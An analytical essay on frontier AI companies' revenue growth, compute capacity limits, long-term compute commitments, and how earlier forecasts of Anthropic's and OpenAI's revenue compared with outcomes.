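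There are signs that use no longer grows fast enough to offset the price cuts, but Ramp suggests these may only reflect many engineers taking holidays in August. Spending has also dipped around November and December. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending if use kept growing at its current rate. The evidence so far supports his view. OpenAI's run rate rose about 70% in the quarter that began with its fivefold price cut, although the launch of GPT-6 in September helped. Anthropic's run rate rose in October, just after its own cut.

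Competition will keep pushing prices down. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of closed models can therefore charge a premium mainly for work that open models can't yet do.

Patel concluded that AI labs make money only while they keep improving, because the quality of the alternative limits their margin. Amodei disagreed. He expects three or four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive. He argued that competition among so few sellers doesn't drive profit to zero, and that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. Free models that anyone can run weaken the comparison, because cloud providers don't face that kind of competitor.

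A company can lower its prices without lowering its margin if its models also become cheaper to run. Anthropic attributes the 40% fall in cost per task with Opus 5.5, and a fall of about 25% for typical workloads with Fable 5.1, to lower prices combined with greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. When each answer takes less computing, a company that is short of chips can also serve more customers with the ones it has.

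### How much revenue the chips can support

Amodei gave Patel round figures that imply a supply limit. He thought the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026 and that this number was roughly tripling each year, reaching perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. A gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year. In a separate, deliberately simplified example, a company spends $50 billion of its $100 billion compute budget on serving customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue.

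Multiplying these together gives

revenue limit = gigawatts × yearly cost per gigawatt × share serving customers × revenue per dollar of serving.

With the middle cost of $12.5 billion, the result for 2028 is 100 × $12.5 billion × 0.5 × 3, or about $1.9 trillion, and the result for 2029 is $5.6 trillion. Across the range of costs, the results are $1.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion for 2028 and $4.5 trillion to $6.8 trillion for 2029. Amodei did not do this calculation, and it covers every AI developer, not just two.

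Newer estimates suggest that the 2028 figure is reasonable and the 2029 figure too high. Aigazine's *AI data center power hits 30 GW*, citing Epoch AI, puts worldwide AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak electricity demand. Epoch AI's own tracking implies a higher total. The 99 sites it covers have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%. In September, when it covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. Dividing by that share gives a worldwide total of roughly 43 to 54 gigawatts, which is probably a little too high because the 99 sites hold a larger share than the 86 did.

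Amodei's numbers therefore look more like yearly additions than totals. If the industry had 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and adds 12.5 during the year, it will have about 43 at the end.

The pace of later additions depends on spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If capacity additions grow at the same rate, total capacity reaches 100 gigawatts at the end of 2028, matching Amodei's round figure, but only 161 at the end of 2029. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites a forecast by the property firm JLL that all data centres will grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. Even if every new site served AI, AI would have about 127 gigawatts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected 60 gigawatts of AI power use at the end of 2027.

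| Capacity estimate | Date | Gigawatts | Revenue limit, whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's forecast | End of 2027 | 60 | $1.1 trillion |
| Amodei's round figure | 2028 | 100 | $1.9 trillion |
| Additions growing 70% a year | End of 2028 | 100 | $1.9 trillion |
| Additions growing 70% a year | End of 2029 | 161 | $3.0 trillion |
| JLL's forecast, with all new sites for AI | 2030 | 127 | $2.4 trillion |
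| Amodei's round figure | 2029 | 300 | $5.6 trillion |

OpenAI and Anthropic can use only part of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. An illustration Epoch AI published in May 2026 assumes that the two companies start with a 20% share and that their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

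On that path, with additions growing 70% a year, computing capacity would support revenue for the two companies of about $0.38 trillion at the end of 2027, $0.8 trillion at the end of 2028 and $1.7 trillion at the end of 2029. If revenue tripled every year from $130 billion, it would reach $0.39 trillion, $1.17 trillion and $3.5 trillion on those dates. Capacity would therefore allow about one more year of tripling, after which revenue could slightly more than double each year.

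The limits depend on how much revenue each dollar of computing brings in. Amodei's example implies $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of total compute, and Anthropic earned $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve paying customers, and each dollar of that compute brought in about $6.80. If Anthropic used half its compute to serve paying customers and still earned $6.80 per dollar, the limits would more than double. Falling prices lower the limits by reducing the revenue from each unit of computing, unless efficiency improves just as fast.

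Anthropic's growth has come almost as much from earning more revenue per dollar of compute as from spending more on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 14.7 times as high as a year earlier (up 1,368%) and its compute and infrastructure costs were 4 times as high (up 300%), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue per dollar of these costs therefore rose by a factor of 3.7.

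Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute then fell. The company spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, including $8.95 billion in the first half, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $1.73 per dollar of compute. Compute spending grew more than 75% from the previous quarter, while revenue grew 47%. A chip shortage therefore doesn't explain the slowdown well, unless most of the new capacity went to training or arrived too late in the quarter to sell.

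OpenAI also seems to have enough computing capacity for its projected growth. Epoch AI reports that the company expected "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would support about $225 billion a year on Amodei's ratios, more than twice the $105 billion that OpenAI reportedly projects for 2027. OpenAI has many users who pay nothing, so its capacity would support less revenue than that. Still, demand and prices seem likely to limit its growth in 2027 more than computing capacity does.

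### Ordering capacity before the customers arrive

Amodei fears that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it planned for growth of 10x a year and got 5x, because it has to reserve data centres one to two years ahead. He told Patel that buying $1 trillion of computing a year would mean committing $5 trillion, because the contracts would run for five years.

The lead time magnifies the mistake. Let p be the growth multiple the company plans for, a the multiple it achieves and L the lead time in years. Its capacity is then too large by a factor of

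(p/a)^L.

If a company plans for twice the annual growth multiple it achieves, it has twice the capacity it needs after one year and four times what it needs after two. In Amodei's simplified example, revenue is 1.5 times the compute bill, so, ignoring other costs, the company loses money once its capacity exceeds 1.5 times what it needs. The table shows the slowest growth at which it would break even.

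| Planned growth | Break-even if ordered one year ahead | Break-even if ordered two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 6.7x | 8.2x |
| 5x | 3.3x | 4.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 2.4x |

A company that orders computing capacity two years ahead and plans for revenue to triple each year loses money if growth averages less than about 2.4x a year, roughly the low end of estimates of the companies' current combined growth. A careful company will therefore order for slower growth than it expects, leaving the market with less capacity than it would need to keep revenue on trend.

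Ordering too little computing capacity can also hurt a company. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with Amazon's plan to invest $200 billion in 2026 alone. Amazon can cover the losses from a mistake with its other businesses, but Anthropic cannot, because it gets nearly all its revenue from AI. In 2026, however, Anthropic ordered too little. Its prospectus, quoted in Mint, states that the company had "significantly underestimated our compute requirements" and that the shortage had held back its products. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made up part of the gap by renting one whole data centre and part of a second from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Capacity bought at short notice usually costs more per unit.

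Amodei argued that profit in this industry results largely from errors in forecasting demand. A company makes money when demand exceeds its forecast, because customers use capacity it had meant for research, and loses money when demand falls short and researchers get the spare capacity. Anthropic's year fits this account well. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled in three months.

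By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to far more, with $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion is due within twelve months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year depended on how much customers used its services, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

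These commitments suggest how much growth Anthropic has prepared for. If each dollar of the $70.7 billion brought in $1.73 of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in about $122 billion in the year to September 2027. If its run rate tripled smoothly from September's $71 billion, it would take in $129 billion, so its contracts nearly cover one more year of 3x growth. The remaining $381 billion, due by the end of 2030, averages $117 billion a year, enough for about $200 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio. At 3x growth, Anthropic's run rate would pass that level in September 2027. Tripling again would require large new orders, which Anthropic would have to place soon because of the lead times.

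The total could change. Tom's Hardware lists a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, while most of the other large deals allow it to leave only if the supplier fails. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist quoted by Mint, is almost certain that Anthropic and Amazon will renegotiate their ten-year agreement long before it ends, since planning beyond three or four years is "throwing darts in the dark". If he is right, the later commitments are weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects than the payments due in the next year.

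### When revenue pays for better models

Capability and supply also affect each other through the compute feedback loop, in which revenue and the investment it attracts pay for the computing that improves the models. According to *Anthropic's IPO*, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, slightly more than a year of its contracted payments.

The loop speeds up growth only if extra compute brings in enough extra revenue. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4x to 5x a year, which is about two-thirds of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. For a rough calculation, suppose that this growth accounts for half of the 15 points that the index gains each year, and better software for the other half. Ten times the compute would then add about 11.5 points, which would raise revenue about sixfold under the AI Futures Project's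 formula. If a company relied on compute alone to grow, its training spending would therefore grow faster than its revenue. Revenue would keep pace with compute only if compute accounted for at least about two-thirds of the yearly gain, though cheaper chips would lower that threshold somewhat.

Outside investors have so far covered the gap between revenue and spending, and growth in revenue per compute dollar has helped, but both have limits. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their share of that capacity, their compute can grow faster than the total. Once they can't, growth of 4x a year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, about 3% of world GDP. Epoch AI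 thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

If the spending levels off instead, Epoch AI does not expect growth to stop suddenly. The stock of chips would keep growing for years on a flat budget, newer chips would do more work per dollar, and developers could keep improving their models with a fixed amount of compute. Revenue growth would slow towards the growth rate of the chip stock, adjusted up for efficiency gains and down for lower prices.

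## How earlier revenue forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been projecting AI revenue since at least 2024, long enough to compare some of their forecasts with the companies' actual revenue. Most of these forecasts were too low, including several by the companies themselves.

The oldest projection in the table below comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the recent growth of OpenAI's run rate. The prediction market *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?* quotes the passage. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the run rates of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives revenue figures for a fictional leading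 company. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first of these figures with what happened.

Anthropic's target for 2025 comes from Palazzolo and Efrati's *It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*. The 2026 targets for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey* reports a poll of more than 300 people at an industry event, mostly investors and founders of AI companies. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives two more forecasts, Todd's own and one by superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

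A figure above 1 in the last column means the forecast was too low. Outcomes for 2026 are the latest figures or estimates, since the year is not over.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Doubling every six months | OpenAI run rate of $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025 | $5.5 billion at the start of 2025 | 0.55 |
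| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | Median answer | Three companies' run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, around the start of 2025 | Company plan | 2025 revenue of $2 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.3 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Scenario | Leading company's run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | 1.1 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Scenario | Leading company's run rate of $38 billion in September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.9 |
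| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Company plan | 2026 revenue of $30 billion | About $35 billion | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | Company plan | 2026 revenue of $15 billion | About $53 billion | 3.5 |
| Founders and investors, 2025 | Median answer | OpenAI run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2026 | About $50 billion | 1.7 |
| Amodei, late 2025 | Judgment | $20 billion to $50 billion for Anthropic in 2026 | $53 billion of revenue, $81 billion run rate | Above the range |
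| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 4.1x a year from $20 billion | Combined run rate of $82 billion at the end of 2026 | About $130 billion | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | A constant-growth line for each company | Anthropic passes OpenAI in August 2026 at $43 billion | April, at about $30 billion | Four months early |
| Superforecasters, date not given | Judgment | Combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026 | About $130 billion | 1.4 |
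| Todd, date not given | Judgment | Frontier revenue of $225 billion at the end of 2026 | About $130 billion | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Company outlook | OpenAI run rate of $70 billion at the end of 2026 | About $50 billion in late November | 0.7 |

*Битва ИИ-гигантов*, the Azerbaijani site Minval's Russian retelling of an article in The Economist, gives expected 2026 revenue of $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI. It is unclear whether Amodei's range referred to revenue or run rate, but Anthropic should finish above it on either measure.

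### Why the low forecasts were low

The AI Digest question also ran on the forecasting site Metaculus, where *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asked for "annualized revenues by December 31st 2025". Some AI Digest forecasters may have forecast revenue for the whole year by mistake, which would give a lower number. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used the full year, according to Epoch AI.

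The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting point. Its figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's run rate in August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the outdated figure. Applying 3.4x to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure could explain roughly half of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many forecasters extrapolated 2x to 3x a year and the companies' revenue grew 4.8x.

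Half of these forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were close on several other tests of AI capability too, but they did not predict well how much customers would pay for the models.

AI 2027 made a similar mistake, projecting capability growth that was too fast and revenue growth that was too slow. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the scenario's quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the projected pace, while revenue was slightly ahead. One of the graders later wrote, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead since. The scenario gives the leading company a run rate of $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had $81 billion by the end of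 October. The scenario misjudged how capability and revenue are related, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that derives revenue from capability.

The AI Futures Project's trend of 4.1x growth a year was nearly right about growth but started from too low a revenue figure. Applied to the actual $30 billion at the end of 2025, the same trend gives $123 billion for the end of 2026, within 6% of the actual figure.

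Company plans were low partly because a company that misses a target disappoints investors, and one that orders too much computing capacity risks bankruptcy. Even so, many people doubted that companies of this size could double or triple their revenue in a year, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026). Timothy B. Lee, who runs the newsletter, had given an 80% chance that both companies would meet their 2026 targets, and both are on course to do so.

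### Todd's review and the superforecasters

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But the companies' revenue plans for 2025 and 2026 were too low.

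Todd reports that superforecasters expected a combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July. He doesn't quote the question, but the forecast probably comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

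Even with a more realistic $35 billion for OpenAI in place of the investors' inflated figure, adding Anthropic's $65 billion still gives a July total of $100 billion.

The superforecasters did not expect a sharp slowdown. Their $90 billion forecast implied growth of about 3.3x a year if they made it in August 2025, when the combined run rate was about $18 billion, or 3x if they made it at the end of 2025. Either rate would have been a good forecast for OpenAI, whose run rate grew about 2.3x in the first eleven months of 2026, but they did not anticipate Anthropic's ninefold growth in ten months.

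Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in concluding that AI is progressing faster than people think. But he reports that his own median revenue forecast of $225 billion looks too optimistic. "Frontier revenue" might include more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic, but the other dedicated developers are too small to close a gap of $95 billion.

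### A crossing that came early

Epoch AI's separate projections for Anthropic and OpenAI showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in August 2026. AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already ahead in early April, at $30 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI count cloud sales differently, but Anthropic's revenue would have passed OpenAI's under either method. Subtracting cloud partners' fees would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%, to between $27 billion and $28 billion. OpenAI would have stayed ahead only if a change of method had added several billion dollars to its own figure.

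Epoch AI's projections for early April were about $19 billion for Anthropic and $28 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's actual revenue was about 60% above its projection and OpenAI's was about 13% below, and both errors made Anthropic overtake OpenAI sooner than projected. Epoch AI had also tried a slower growth rate for Anthropic, 7x a year, which had Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in December and would have been further off.

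Extended to the end of 2026, the two lines reach about $103 billion and $68 billion, or $171 billion together. The actual total is about $130 billion. The same forecast was too low for April and too high for December.

### Other forecasts that were too high

Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and wrote that on this trend it would be about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. Doubling every six months from $2 billion gives $6.3 billion at the end of 2024 and $8 billion in February 2025. OpenAI's run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so the trend was only about 15% too high, and most of the forecast's error came from rounding the trend up to $10 billion.

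Traders on the prediction market that quotes him were more cautious. Betting play money, they gave OpenAI a 31% chance of passing $10 billion by the first quarter of 2025 and a 65% chance by the third. A smooth path between OpenAI's reported figures passes $10 billion in about June 2025, close to the middle of their range, so they were right to discount the trend in this case.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, also criticizes Aschenbrenner for a sketch in which AI revenue reaches a run rate of about $100 billion. It calls actual revenue "meaningfully behind", citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic had reached $47 billion in May, and the two companies together reached about $100 billion by the end of July. The sketch was therefore at most slightly late when the post appeared in June.

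### Constant growth against fading growth

Forecasts are hard to compare when they have different dates and starting figures, so a cleaner test is to apply two simple rules to the same data and see which would have done better. Under the constant-growth rule, revenue grows by the same multiple as in the previous year. Under the fading rule, the continuous growth rate halves every two years, roughly as Anthropic's November 2025 plan implied, so each year's rate is about 71% of the one before. The table uses the combined run rate, in billions of dollars.

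| Data up to | Forecast for | Constant growth | Fading growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 20 | 14 | 30 |
| End of 2025 | End of 2026 | 139 | 88 | 130 |
| End of 2024 | End of 2026 | 62 | 25 | 130 |

Constant-growth forecasts were closer to actual revenue than fading-growth forecasts in all three cases. They were still too low in two of them because growth sped up in 2025. Over two years, the constant-growth forecast was less than half of actual revenue, and the fading-growth forecast was a fifth.

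The result reverses if the test starts a year earlier, and a forecast of a sharp slowdown would have been right. If OpenAI's revenue had kept growing at its 2023 pace of 13.8x a year, it would have risen from $2 billion at the start of 2024 to about $28 billion by the end of the year, five times what OpenAI reached.

Extrapolating from a short period is even riskier. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A commenter on Schubert's post calculated that this pace, about 80x a year, would bring it to $800 billion by December, but called it "stupid" to project that growth over the rest of the year. At the end of October, the run rate was about a tenth of $800 billion.

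A longer window worked much better for the same company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Anthropic's run rate was still growing tenfold each year. Another year at that rate, starting from $9 billion, gives $90 billion at the end of 2026, and Anthropic needs to grow only 11% in November and December to reach that. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) reported an expectation of $100 billion this year, which would require 23% growth over the same two months. Amodei was right to think it too risky to buy computing capacity on the assumption of tenfold growth, but that assumption may turn out to be the best forecast anyone had for Anthropic in 2026.

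### How many tests this really is

Most of the dozen or so forecasts in the table are not independent tests, because they share data and their results have the same cause. The AI Futures Project took its 4.1x trend from Epoch AI's figures, and Todd used Epoch AI's data to check the superforecasters. The Metaculus question was a copy of the AI Digest's. Almost every low forecast missed because Anthropic grew much faster than anyone had planned for, first in 2025 and then in early 2026.

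How accurate all three forecasts look depends on Anthropic's unusually good year. If Anthropic had grown 3.4x in 2026, the pace of OpenAI's trend, and OpenAI had earned what it did, Anthropic's run rate would be about $31 billion and the combined figure would be $81 billion. The AI Futures Project's forecast of $82 billion would then look almost exactly right, the superforecasters' forecast would be slightly too high, and the combined figure would fall within Amodei's range.

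People studying these two companies in 2026 also chose them because they succeeded. If 27 companies have just tripled their revenue, and each has a one-in-three chance of tripling again in any year, then on average one of them will triple three years in a row. A forecaster who always predicted a slowdown would be right about most of the 27 but wrong three times in a row about the company that people now study. Judged by that company alone, predicting slowdowns would look foolish, although it was the better policy for the group.

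This objection is weak against the forecasts in the table. The AI Digest named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before 2025 began, and the companies' own plans projected their own revenue. Selection matters more for the broader lesson that fast trends tend to continue, because companies whose growth collapsed early never attracted forecasts of this kind.

Median forecasts also make the record look worse than it was. When seven people had answered the Metaculus question, their combined forecast was $15.7 billion, but they gave a one-in-four chance to anything above $29.8 billion. The outcome of $30.4 billion was therefore only moderately surprising. Todd's $225 billion was also inside his own interval. A fair assessment would use the whole distribution, but most of the forecasts in the table were single numbers. Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024) shows that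 forecasters raised their estimate to $29.8 billion as the year went on.

Some of the latest projections have instead been too high. OpenAI's October outlook of $70 billion came just before its run rate stalled, and the sum of Epoch AI's two lines is too high by December. Forecasters who concluded in 2025 that they should have trusted the trend may have done so just as growth began to slow, though a few months of data are not enough to be sure.

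### One year ahead and five years ahead

None of the graded forecasts extended much more than two years ahead. Over that period the models' projections differ little, so an accurate forecast from one is weak evidence against the others. The table shows the combined run rate, in trillions of dollars, on three paths from the same starting point.

| Path | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 3x a year | 0.39 | 32 |
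| Logistic, with a ceiling of $10 trillion | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| Growth rate with a two-year half-life | 0.33 | 1.8 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks constant tripling and growth that fades with a two-year half-life are equally likely. If the combined run rate at the end of 2027 is exactly the $390 billion that constant tripling predicts, the forecaster's probability for constant tripling should rise only from 50% to about 58%. The update is small because the gap between the two predictions, about 17% on a logarithmic scale, is smaller than the 21% by which yearly growth has typically varied. The result would not help distinguish constant tripling from the logistic path at all, yet by 2031 the constant-tripling forecast is about 4 times the logistic one and about 18 times the one with fading growth.

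If a forecaster expects revenue to triple every year but it doubles on average, the forecast will be 50% too high after one year, which is a smaller error than in most of the forecasts in the record. After five years at those rates, the forecast will be 7.6 times actual revenue.

The forecasts that came true in 2025 and 2026 also covered a period when revenue was too small for any limit on total spending to matter. So far the companies have grown from almost nothing to a thousandth of world GDP. Five more years of tripling annually would take them to about a fifth.

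OpenAI's projection of its own 2030 revenue more than doubled in about a year, even though 2030 was getting closer. It rose from $200 billion in autumn 2025 to $350 billion in July 2026, and the company has recently told investors to expect $446 billion, according to Minval. Outsiders, who see much less of the company's accounts, should allow for errors at least that large.
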